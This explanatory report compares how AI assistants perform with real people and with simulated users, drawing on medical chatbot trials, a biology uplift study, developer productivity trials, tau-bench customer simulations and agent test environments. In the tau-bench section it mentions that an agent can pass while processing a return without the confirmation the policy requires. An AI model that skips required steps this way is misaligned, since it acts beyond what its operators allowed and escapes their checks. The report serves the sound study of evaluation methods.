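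Even so, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, but many participants then left it out of their answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

On average, the three models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when working alone. They named one in about 69% of conversations with people, and people included one in less than 34.5% of their final answers. The first drop was about 26 percentage points and the second was at least 34. A model that knew more would do little to reduce the second drop, because the model had already named a relevant condition in those conversations.

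The scoring may exaggerate the total loss. One correct condition was enough to score, so a model that lists several possibilities has more chances than a person who writes down one. The scores for level of care avoid this problem because everyone picks a single option, and the gap there was much smaller (56.3% against less than 44.2%).

The models' ranking changed too. Command R+ scored lowest when naming conditions on its own and highest in conversation, although the models' margins of error in conversation (about 6 points either way) overlap.

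### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They tested the models on 236 questions about relevant conditions from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing exam questions. For each of the 30 pairings of model and scenario, they compared the model's exam score with the success rates of the people who had used that model. The exam score was higher than people's success rate at naming conditions in all 30 pairings, and higher than their success rate at choosing the level of care in 26.

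The researchers found that models' exam scores were largely uncorrelated with users' results, so a developer couldn't estimate users' results by subtracting a fixed amount from the exam score. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while people using it scored below 20%. Exam scores were imprecise for medical conditions with few questions (tinnitus had only six), which would weaken any correlation, but most conditions had at least 19.

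For the other comparison, the researchers replaced the participants with simulated patients played by GPT-4o. They ran each scenario ten times with each model, for a total of 300 conversations. The simulated patients chose the right level of care in 57.3% of cases and named a relevant condition in 60.7%, well above the figures for people. They also varied much less than people did. In 26 of the 30 pairings of scenario and model, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did.

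The researchers fitted a straight line through the results for each model to see whether the simulation at least identified the scenarios that people found hard. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients did 10 points better on one scenario than on another, people also did 10 points better.

| Slope (95% margin) | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of care | 0.33 (± 0.25) | 0.31 (± 0.31) | 0.20 (± 0.38) |
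| Relevant conditions | −0.01 (± 0.34) | −0.17 (± 0.29) | −0.01 (± 0.51) |

For the level of care, a score 10 points higher in simulation corresponded to a score only 2 or 3 points higher among people. For naming conditions, the simulated scores showed no sign of a relationship with the scores among people.

The slopes for level of care are so shallow partly because the simulated patients' scores were all-or-nothing. A slope, unlike a correlation, depends on how widely each set of scores is spread. If simulated results run from 0% to 100% while people's run from 20% to 70%, the slope is only about 0.5 even when both groups agree perfectly on which scenarios are hard. This difference in spread can't explain the slopes near zero. However, GPT-4o played every simulated patient from one set of instructions, so the trial doesn't rule out better simulated users. Researchers have tested others in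 customer service.

### Medical students and laboratory novices

The Oxford participants were members of the public, and people with more training can benefit much more from a model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model were right, compared with none of those without one. The students probably knew better than the Oxford participants which findings to report. They also had more to gain, since at least one of the cases was too hard for them without help, whereas the Oxford scenarios described common conditions that people could look up.

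In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help novices acquire biological skills that could be misused, so a large benefit would have been worrying. They randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants attended four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Staff mixed the two groups' samples before testing them, so the assessors couldn't tell which participants had used a model.

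The main measure was completion of three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 in the internet group, who had no models (6.6%). Nine successes among 153 people are too few to distinguish a useless tool from a fairly useful one. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without, and outside forecasters had expected 27% and 12%. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

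Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned beforehand. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling. The intermediate steps were more informative, with a larger share of people with language models than without them reaching the step in 21 of the 22 cases tracked.

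Between week 2 and week 8, participants who had models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

A language model can't do laboratory work by itself, so this trial couldn't test the system alone on the same tasks. Hong and colleagues could only compare their results with written biology benchmarks, on which leading models outperform experts. This comparison can't show how much of the models' knowledge didn't reach participants through conversation, and how much reached them but didn't help because the work also takes practical skill.

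### Developers who thought they were faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, in which 16 software developers did their own work. The developers had contributed to large open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin toss to decide, for each task, whether the developer could use AI tools.

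Randomising tasks instead of people lets researchers compare each developer with themselves, which helps when a study has only 16 developers. Fixing the tasks beforehand also avoids misleading measures of output such as lines of code, which would increase if an AI tool wrote a longer program to do the same job.

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Economists and machine learning experts predicted even larger savings, of 39% and 38%. Afterwards, the developers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it. The developers were still quite good at predicting which tasks would take the most time, with a correlation of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times.

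The 19% slowdown is a statistically adjusted figure. In the raw averages, tasks with AI took 34% longer, but the coin tosses had given the AI condition slightly harder tasks, judging by the developers' advance estimates, which the researchers used to correct for the difference. The developers knew their projects extremely well and the projects were large and old, both of which seem to have contributed to the slowdown. Becker and colleagues caution that AI may save a lot of time on new or unfamiliar code.

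METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% for this slowdown. It also describes a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. AI appeared to reduce the time taken by 18% for the original developers (confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more).

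METR considers these figures unreliable because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. The experiment therefore missed the people and tasks most likely to benefit from AI, and METR thinks the true time savings are probably larger. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

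METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and a return to set tasks. It could also randomise developers rather than tasks, but even more people might then refuse to take part, since some would have to work without AI on every task. A team testing before release is in an easier position because its control group doesn't have to give up a system they already depend on.

The gap between the developers' beliefs and their measured times shows the risk of relying on users' opinions, as much of the research on health chatbots still does. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of earlier studies, found ten studies on assessing symptoms and managing one's own care. Their evidence was mainly people's own reports of their perceptions and use.

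### Objections to these trials

The Oxford participants used their chatbots between August and October 2024, so the models were old when the results appeared 16 months later. An OpenAI spokesperson said in CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* that ChatGPT's current models are significantly better at health questions than the one in the trial, which the company has retired. One of the trial's researchers replies in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions for patient triage suggest the same problems remain. Those studies can support the reply only if members of the public took part in them, and the same limitation applies to OpenAI's internal data on model errors.

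Lack of medical knowledge explains little of users' failure to name conditions. The models alone named a relevant one in 94.9% of cases, so perfect knowledge would add only about 5 points. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini has since reached 97.4% on US licensing exam questions, but exam scores predicted users' results poorly in the Oxford trial. A newer model could help people more if it asked about missing symptoms and stated its conclusion more clearly. It could also give better advice on the level of care, which the older models got wrong almost half the time even without users.

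Only repeating the studies with people would show how much has changed. The Oxford team plans similar studies in other countries and languages, and over time, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax (*Study*, 2026). METR's estimate changed from 19% more time to 18% less among developers who took part twice. Even allowing for the flaws in the second experiment, this suggests that such results can go out of date within a year.

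Another objection, made by Ethan Goh of Stanford University in CNA's article, is that people acting out an illness may behave differently from people who are ill. A participant with an invented headache can't check whether their neck is stiff, and someone earning £2.25 for the whole study has little reason to type out every symptom. But the control group had the same invented illnesses and the same pay, so role-play can explain the difference between the groups only if it worsens chatbot users' results more. It might, because chatbot users have to describe their symptoms fully to have a useful conversation, whereas a search takes only a few words.

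Bean and colleagues used invented cases to avoid putting patients at risk, and recommend more realistic tests once models succeed on these cases. Google has already tested its chatbot with 98 real patients while physicians watched, but Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) notes that the study had no comparison group.

Sample size is a more serious problem for some trials than for others. For a trial that compares two success rates, a common rule gives the number of people needed in each group as roughly

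*n* ≈ 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *p* is the average of the two rates and *d* is the difference the trial should be able to detect. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a rise from 40% to 50%, the airline would need about 400 volunteers in each group. Halving the difference to 5 points would quadruple the number.

With 600 responses per group, the Oxford trial could reliably detect differences of about 8 points in the level of care. It found no significant difference, so a large benefit is unlikely, but a small one is possible. The trial also covered only ten scenarios, and adding participants wouldn't show how people fare with other illnesses. In the study by Hong and colleagues, hardly anyone finished. A larger pilot might have revealed that in time to make the tasks easier or the trial longer.

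The cost of a trial depends mostly on whose time it takes. Payments to the Oxford participants totaled about £2,900, not counting platform fees or the doctors' work. METR paid its 16 developers $150 an hour for a combined total of nearly 500 hours, or about $74,000. It paid $50 an hour in the second experiment and believes the lower rate contributed to developers' reluctance to take part. The laboratory novices attended an average of 37 sessions each, for a combined total of more than 22,000 hours.

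The airline's costs would be closer to those of the Oxford trial, because ordinary passengers are easy to find. At the same rate of pay, 800 volunteers would cost £1,800. The airline couldn't repeat such a trial after every change to the assistant's instructions, but it could afford one before each major release.

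## Language models in place of human users

A developer may change an assistant's instructions dozens of times between trials with people and want to know each time whether it still works. Many teams check this with simulated users, which can reply to the assistant message by message as a person would. In the Oxford medical trial, simulated patients predicted real users' results poorly, but one model played all of them from one set of instructions. Two customer service studies also compared simulated users with people, and one tried 31 models as the customer.

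### How a simulated customer works

Both comparisons use the same published tasks. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) describes 165 of them, 115 for an online shop and 50 for an airline. Each business has a database, tools that let an agent read or change it, and a written policy. For example, the airline's policy forbids changes to basic economy flights, and the agent has to apply that rule itself because the booking tool doesn't check it.

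In one retail task, the simulated customer receives instructions that the agent never sees. The customer plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. The instructions also describe her as in debt, sad and "very brief".

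The simulated customer writes an opening message, and the agent replies or calls a tool. Before each later message, the customer's model receives the hidden instruction and the conversation so far, but not the agent's tool calls. When finished, the customer writes a marker that ends the conversation. A program then checks whether the database matches the one correct final state, in which the agent has registered the bottle's return and changed nothing else. It also checks whether the agent's messages contain the two amounts, 54.04 and 41.64. The agent scores 1 if it passes both checks and 0 otherwise.

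Scoring an agent by its end result works only if each simulated user's instruction has exactly one right outcome. Yao and colleagues drafted each instruction, ran an agent on it, and fixed any ambiguity, such as a missing preference between two payment methods. They still traced 4 of 40 failed runs to a faulty instruction. Such precise instructions also make the test somewhat less realistic, because real customers often contact a shop before they have decided what they want. The scoring also doesn't check how the agent reached the result, so an agent that processes a return without asking for confirmation can pass even though the policy requires it to ask.

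In 2024, a retail conversation cost $0.38 for the agent and $0.23 for the simulated customer, so one run of all 115 retail tasks cost about $70. (Yao and colleagues give a figure of around $200, which is closer to the cost of three runs.) Conversations with people cost far more. The 909 conversations between people and language models in *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) cost about $10,000, or $11 each.

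Unlike a human volunteer, a simulated customer can also repeat a task without remembering earlier attempts, which let Yao and colleagues measure how consistently agents solved the same task. The best agent at the time, built on GPT-4o, solved 61% of retail tasks on average, but its chance of solving the same task eight times in a row was just under 25%. If every task had been equally hard, that chance would have been 2% (0.61⁸). The agent must therefore have solved some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever, which a single run of each task would not have revealed.

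Later benchmarks have extended the method. *MUA-RL* (2025) explains that in τ²-bench the simulated customer can use tools too, as a customer does when following technical support instructions. *T1-Bench* (2026) also relies entirely on simulated customers. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) adds emotional behaviour, which only two of the eleven earlier benchmarks in its comparison include.

### The same 165 tasks with people

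In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced τ-bench's simulated customer with 451 people living in the United States. Participants read the hidden instructions and played the customers. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, so the researchers could compare people with other people. Then 31 language models played the same customers. The agent, built on GPT-5.2, and the scorer stayed the same throughout.

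The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models that stood in for users, reaching 77.8% with one of them. An airline that relied on that model would expect the agent to fail 22% of the time, but it failed 36% of the time with people.

To measure how closely a simulator resembles people, Zhou and colleagues created the User-Sim Index, which is the plain average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four describe behaviour: communication style, how much information the customer gives and how early, how the customer asks questions and expresses doubt, and how the customer reacts to errors. Each of these averages several features that a program can count. If a feature has the value *M* among simulated customers and *H* among people, its score is

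100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

For example, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's score for this feature is therefore 100 × 2 × 1.0 / 30.0, or about 7.

The fifth score is 100 minus the calibration error in percentage points. The sixth compares how the model and people rate the same conversations on measures such as efficiency and whether they would use the agent again.

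| | Groups of people compared with each other | Best simulator (DeepSeek-V3.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Information | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Questions and doubt | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Task outcomes (100 minus calibration error) | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 |

Groups of people score 92.7 out of 100 when compared with each other, so that is the practical ceiling for a simulator. The best simulator comes close in task outcomes and falls furthest short in its style and ratings.

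A simulator with a high index doesn't necessarily predict an agent's success rate accurately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an index of 60.3, but its calibration error of 8.1 points was no larger than the error between groups of people. GPT-5.1 had a much better index, 73.5, but a calibration error of 17.2 points. Calibration error is therefore the better criterion for a team that mainly wants to predict how often its agent will succeed, while the behavioural scores matter more to a team that wants to read realistic conversations.

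More capable models weren't reliably better at playing customers either. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7 on the index, while the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7.

### Why simulated customers are easier to serve

Simulated customers tend to give the agent everything it needs at once. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When a person played the customer, the conversation took eight turns. The agent asked for a name, postcode and order number, but the person typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273", then had to try again with a user ID, and later couldn't say which order it was. When GPT-4o played the customer, the conversation took three turns. GPT-4o answered in full sentences, then confirmed the item, the order number and the refund method in a single message. This made the conversation a much weaker test of whether the agent could help someone who was vague.

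Language models acting as users are also more polite than people. GPT-4o used a word such as "please" or "thanks" in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people. The models seldom push back when something goes wrong. In an airline task, a person whose agent had found the wrong booking wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o apologised, asked for help finding the right booking, and suggested that the agent carry on with another request. It changed its approach or asked for an alternative in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people.

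Zhou and colleagues counted these habits with word lists and text patterns across all messages, including those that didn't follow an error. The counts show that simulated customers complain less in general, but not how they respond to a particular mistake. The researchers also didn't vary the habits one at a time, so the study can't show how much each one adds to the agent's success rate.

The human results also have weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to exclude conversations in which participants played their roles badly or answered the survey carelessly. The remaining participants may have been more careful than real customers, so the true gap could be larger. But participants had to work out from written instructions what they had ordered and why they wanted to return it, which real customers already know. This could make people's results look worse than they would be in real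 use.

### When the scorer and the customer disagree

After each conversation, participants said whether the agent had completed their task. They judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's scorer marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as successes. If the 63.6% success rate covers the same 495 conversations, the scorer's result differed from the participant's judgment in nearly half of them.

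Neither the participants nor the scorer can be the final authority on whether an agent succeeded. Participants can't see the database, so a confirmation message may satisfy them even if the agent ordered the wrong item, and the scorer may reject a valid solution that its author didn't foresee. Zhou and colleagues note that an earlier audit found faults in τ-bench's tasks and scoring. The scorer also gives a score of 1 both for completing a request and for correctly refusing one. It passed 81% of the conversations in which participants said a policy had prevented the agent from helping and that the agent had explained this clearly.

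Using the simulated customer as the judge doesn't solve the problem, because its ratings differ from people's. GPT-5.1's ratings were higher than people's by 55% of the scale for how human the agent seemed and by 18% for overall performance, but slightly lower for task completion.

An airline could have staff compare the final booking with the customer's request in a sample of conversations where the scorer and the customer disagree. That would show whether the customer had overlooked a mistake or the scorer had rejected a valid solution.

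### Dialect, age and the choice of simulator

An agent's results vary with the person using it. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play customers in 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. The US participants were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, in three age groups. Most groups had about 40 people, and each person did four tasks.

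| Age | Standard American English: agent's success | Calibration error | African American Vernacular English: agent's success | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| All | 50.6% | 11.7 | 39.4% | 20.3 |

The agent served speakers of African American Vernacular English worse at every age, and the gap grew from about 8 points among the youngest to 19 among the oldest. The oldest group of these speakers had only 22 people, so its figures are less certain. The overall gap remained after the researchers allowed for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. However, participants' dialect and race always coincided, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from the effects of other differences between the two groups.

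Among 18-to-34-year-olds, success rates in the other three countries ranged from 43.5% in Kenya to 46.2% in India, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant.

Seshadri and colleagues also ran all 115 retail tasks with the same agent but different models as the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This spread of almost 9 points is larger than the 5 points between the three best agents on these tasks in the original τ-bench results. A developer who changed both the agent and the simulated customer could therefore mistake an easier customer for a better agent. Sonnet 4.5 may also have seen the published tasks during training, and the researchers couldn't separate the effect of this from that of its greater ability.

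### Calibration error

An average success rate can look right even when a simulator is wrong about most tasks. Calibration error is meant to reveal this by comparing success rates within each group of similarly difficult tasks. If *sᵢ* is the success rate in group *i* with simulated users and *hᵢ* is the rate with people, then

calibration error = Σ *wᵢ* × |*hᵢ* − *sᵢ*|

where *wᵢ* is the group's share of all the human conversations. The vertical bars mean that the formula ignores the direction of each difference, so an overestimate in one group can't cancel an underestimate in another.

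Seshadri and colleagues ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They grouped the tasks by how many runs succeeded, from none to all five, and chose three tasks from each of the six groups.

The largest errors for US participants were in two of these groups. In the hardest group, the agent never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. In the group where it succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. These differences of 30.8 and 21.0 points average 25.9 points. If the formula had kept their signs, they would have mostly cancelled, leaving an average of 4.9 points.

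The calibration error over all six groups was 15.1 points. Comparing overall success rates can miss such errors. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 50% of the simulated ones, but the calibration error for this group was 11.7 points.

Part of the error in the hardest group comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. If an agent solves a task 30% of the time with simulated customers, it will fail all five runs about one time in six (0.7⁵ = 17%). Some tasks in the 0% group were probably of this kind, and the agent would have done better on them in another five simulated runs. The simulator also couldn't overestimate success in this group, since its rate was zero. The 21-point overestimate in the 60% group is stronger evidence, because an error there could have gone either way.

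Some tasks that consistently fail with a simulated customer may still succeed with a person. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, and attributed 40% of the simulated failures to the simulated customer alone. If a model playing the customer misreads an instruction the same way every time, a task could look impossible even though many people would have no trouble with it.

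These results are compatible with Zhou and colleagues' finding that most simulators make the agent look better than it is. With GPT-4o as the customer, the average success rate was 67.8% over all 115 retail tasks, compared with 50% in the balanced sample of 18. A full benchmark therefore has a larger share of tasks on which the agent usually succeeds in simulation, and a smaller share on which a simulator makes it look worse than it is. An airline should expect its assistant's overall score to fall when people replace the simulated customers, but it shouldn't conclude that the assistant is useless for a problem just because every simulated customer failed with it.

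The causes of failure differ too. The researchers blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated users but only 24.5% of those with human users. The human users alone were responsible for 62.2% of the failures in their conversations, often because they were ambiguous, misunderstood something or followed only part of the instructions. A team that reads only simulated conversations will see many errors in the agent's actions but too few cases where the agent should have noticed that the customer was confused.

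### Attempts to make simulated users more realistic

Telling a model to behave more like a person can make it a less realistic substitute for one overall. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. Across 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on the same tasks. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and signs of emotion became rarer. The User-Sim Index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

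Seshadri and colleagues made a smaller change, telling the simulated customer to use polite words at most once or twice per conversation. The agent's success rate fell from 50.0% to 46.7%, three fewer successes in 90 runs, so politeness alone probably explains little of the agent's advantage. Calibration improved for Indian and Kenyan participants and for speakers of African American Vernacular English, but worsened for Nigerian participants and speakers of Standard American English. Giving the customer a typical name and a home city improved calibration by 7.9 points for India but worsened it by 8.6 for Kenya.

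Chance may account for some of these changes. After the politeness instruction, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty group. But if an agent succeeds on a task half the time, two sets of five runs will put the task in different groups about 75% of the time, even with the same instructions. A team that tests a new prompt should first rerun the old one to see how much the results vary without a change.

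Models trained for the role haven't solved the problem either. Zhou and colleagues included four models that other researchers had trained to simulate users or sound human. The models' indexes ranged from 46.9 to 67.2, and one model sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Agents succeeded less often with these models than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' difficulty in following complex instructions, not to greater realism.

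Training on conversations from the same kind of service looks more promising. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,146 conversations in which 897 paid participants shopped for clothes with an assistant made by Google. Without telling participants, the researchers sent about a fifth of the tasks to a deliberately bad assistant that misread keywords and went off on tangents. Reported frustration was more than twice as high with the bad assistant as with the good one (0.16 against 0.06).

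Meshi and colleagues used the bad assistant to test whether a simulator had learned how people react or had only memorised how they talk to a good assistant. They built one simulator that followed written instructions, one that looked up three similar human conversations before each message, and one that was trained on the human conversations. They gave the last two only conversations with the good assistant, then had them talk to the bad assistant.

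Meshi and Goldman (2026), in a summary also called *ConvApparel*, report that the simulator with only written instructions stayed unnaturally polite and patient. The two that drew on human conversations expressed noticeably more frustration and rejected more suggestions, as people did. Even so, a program trained to tell simulated conversations from human ones identified nearly all the simulated ones, partly by their flawless grammar and predictable turn-taking. That may not matter for predicting success rates, because earlier work cited by Meshi and colleagues found that the simulator most similar to people isn't necessarily the best predictor of how a system will perform.

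Dou and colleagues had 107 crowdworkers use nine language models to solve maths problems or write documents, and rate the models. GPT-4o then played each person from a detailed profile that included the person's knowledge, typical message length and way of giving feedback. The profiles raised the correlation between simulated and human ratings from 0.61 to 0.77 for maths and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents, where 1 would mean that the two rankings agreed perfectly. The researchers estimated that the simulation cost less than 3% as much as human evaluation.

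These figures probably overstate how well the method would work for a new product. Dou and colleagues extracted each profile from the conversation they wanted to reproduce, so the simulator already had information about how that conversation went. A developer without such conversations would have to invent the profiles or take them from another service. A rank correlation also doesn't show whether the ratings are at the right level, since a simulator could rate every model two points too high and still put them in the right order.

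Imitating a particular person's choices is harder still. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) had 40 people shop with Amazon's assistant Rufus, then created a simulated "digital twin" of each. The twins matched people's decisions on whether to buy with an F1 score of 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match, but chose the same product in only about 2% of cases. The F1 score may overstate how well the twins predicted purchases, because if people had bought something in 82% of sessions, a twin that always bought would also have scored 0.9. Matching the exact product may be too strict a test, because even the same person might not choose the same product twice from so large a catalogue.

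### Comparing many versions

Simulated users are most useful for comparing systems. If a simulated customer inflates the scores of two versions of an airline's assistant by the same amount, the difference between their scores is still accurate. The airline can run hundreds of simulated conversations overnight, discard the versions that do clearly worse, and repeat the test after every change.

The bias cancels only if it is the same for both versions. If one version asks clearly for missing details and the other asks badly, the two will score similarly with a simulated customer who volunteers everything in the first message, although people would do much better with the clearer version. The correlations that Dou and colleagues found suggest that simulated users can rank assistants reasonably well in tutoring and writing. The two customer-service studies don't show whether simulated users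 can also rank agents, because people used only one agent in each study.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons of agents, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases. Developers should then report whether the agents' ranking and the main conclusions stay the same. The human results can also help correct the simulated scores. The airline could compare ten versions of the rebooking assistant using two or three different simulated customers, kept unchanged throughout, and give only the best two versions to volunteers. The volunteers should vary in age and dialect, because an average over similar people could hide a gap as large as the 19-point one Seshadri and colleagues found among older participants.

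## What built environments reproduce and what they leave out

An agent being tested needs a system to act on as well as a simulated customer to talk to. To test its rebooking assistant safely, the airline has to build a simulated booking system in which flights fill up, fares change and cancelled bookings stay cancelled. Such an environment can reproduce the commands and rules of a workplace almost exactly, but it is much worse at reproducing anything that depends on long stretches of time, real money or people who change their behaviour.

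### The parts of an environment

The builder of a test environment has to define six things. The starting state is everything that is true when a trial begins, such as which seats are free and what each passenger has paid. Tools are the commands the agent can give. Other parties are the people and companies that respond to the agent, such as passengers and airports. A clock determines how much time each action takes. Consequences are the rules for how an action changes the environment. For example, booking the last seat leaves none for the next passenger. A reset returns everything to the starting state before the next trial.

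Xi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *C-World*, describe a system for building such environments for agents that use everyday software. They collected 5,571 tools from 204 applications, including Gmail and GitHub, and set up accounts without personal information for applications that require a login. They discarded tools that they couldn't reach, that didn't run or that returned nothing usable.

To create a task, a language model takes a group of related tools and drafts a request that would plausibly need most of them. The system checks whether the request gives the agent a reason to use those tools and whether its conditions are demanding enough, then revises it. It also removes the tools' names, so the agent has to search the whole collection for suitable ones. For example, a user might ask the agent to send a summary to "the team" without mentioning the messaging program Slack.

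Xi and colleagues put a piece of software they call a state controller between the agent and its tools. It normally passes commands and results back and forth, but it can also make a tool time out, alter a result or change the user's requirements partway through. In one trial, an agent searching for flights got an error indicating that its search tool no longer existed, so it found another flight-search tool and continued. The faults occur at random points, but every model faces the same number of each kind.

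Agents cope less well with faults that are not obvious. DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the models Xi and colleagues tested, switched to another plan in about 84% of cases when a tool was unavailable, but in only 55% when a tool returned an altered result. An airline could use the same technique to test whether its assistant notices when a schedule lookup returns last week's departure time.

### Live services and imitated ones

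C-World can run a task on live services, where the agent's commands go to the real application, or on imitations, where a language model generates the application's response. The model bases each response on the tool's specification, a log of the session so far and a handwritten card that describes how tools of that type usually respond and fail. Because one card covers many similar tools, builders can imitate a tool that nobody has written yet.

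Live services are more faithful than imitated ones, but they cost money, limit how many requests a tester can make and sometimes break down. Testers also can't always undo an agent's actions on a live service. They can restart an imitated mailbox with an empty log, but they can't take back a real email the agent has sent to a stranger. However, an imitated service has no database behind it. When the agent checks how many seats are left on a flight, the model imitating the service produces a plausible number. The log may show that the agent has just booked seat 14C, but nothing ensures that the number reflects that booking.

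The airline could avoid this problem with a working copy, which runs real booking software on copied data. τ-bench's shop and airline databases and stored copies of websites work in a similar way. A copied website has the same pages and stock in every trial, so testers know the right answers in advance and can give every agent the same problem. It leaves out redesigned pages, goods that sell out, cookie notices and checks meant to block automated programs.

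An agent may do worse on a live site than on a copy of it for reasons that have little to do with its ability. If the live site blocks the agent on the first page, the trial doesn't test whether it could have completed a purchase. The scorer can also go out of date, for example if it checks for a price that the shop has since changed. To compare the two sites fairly, evaluators need to run the same tasks on both within a few days and check the live answers by hand.

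### Measuring agreement with reality

Testers who have run several systems in both an imitation and the real setting can measure agreement in two ways. Correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores rise and fall together. If system *i* scores *xᵢ* in the imitation and *yᵢ* in reality, and *x̄* and *ȳ* are the averages, then

correlation = Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)(*yᵢ* − *ȳ*) / √[Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)² × Σ(*yᵢ* − *ȳ*)²]

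A result of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means that they show no linear relationship.

The other approach weights ranking errors by how much they matter. Robotics researchers use a measure called mean maximum rank violation. For each system, the tester finds every other system that the imitation ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and records the largest difference in real score among those pairs (or 0 if there are none). The measure is the average of these numbers, so ranking a bad system above a good one raises it much more than swapping two systems that are almost equally good.

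Suppose the airline tests three versions of its assistant in two simulators, then tries them with real bookings.

| | Real success | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 60% | 85% | 55% |
| Version B | 50% | 75% | 57% |
| Version C | 40% | 65% | 41% |
| Correlation with real success | | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Mean maximum rank violation | | 0 points | 6.7 points |
| Average error in the score | | 25 points | 4.3 points |

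Simulator 1 ranks the versions perfectly even though every score is 25 points too high. It is the better choice if the airline only wants to know which version to develop further. But if the airline releases any version that succeeds at least 70% of the time, Simulator 1 would pass two versions that should fail. Simulator 2 would correctly fail all three, but would lead the airline to prefer B to A.

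Xi and colleagues made this comparison with nine models, running the same 50 tasks on live and imitated services. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the models' rankings rather than their scores. They report a correlation of 0.883 and conclude that imitated services can reliably replace live ones. However, the overall scores they publish for the two modes give a correlation of only 0.60. One gets 0.883 by comparing the imitated ranking with the live ranking after the first turn of each task, before the models had received any feedback on their progress.

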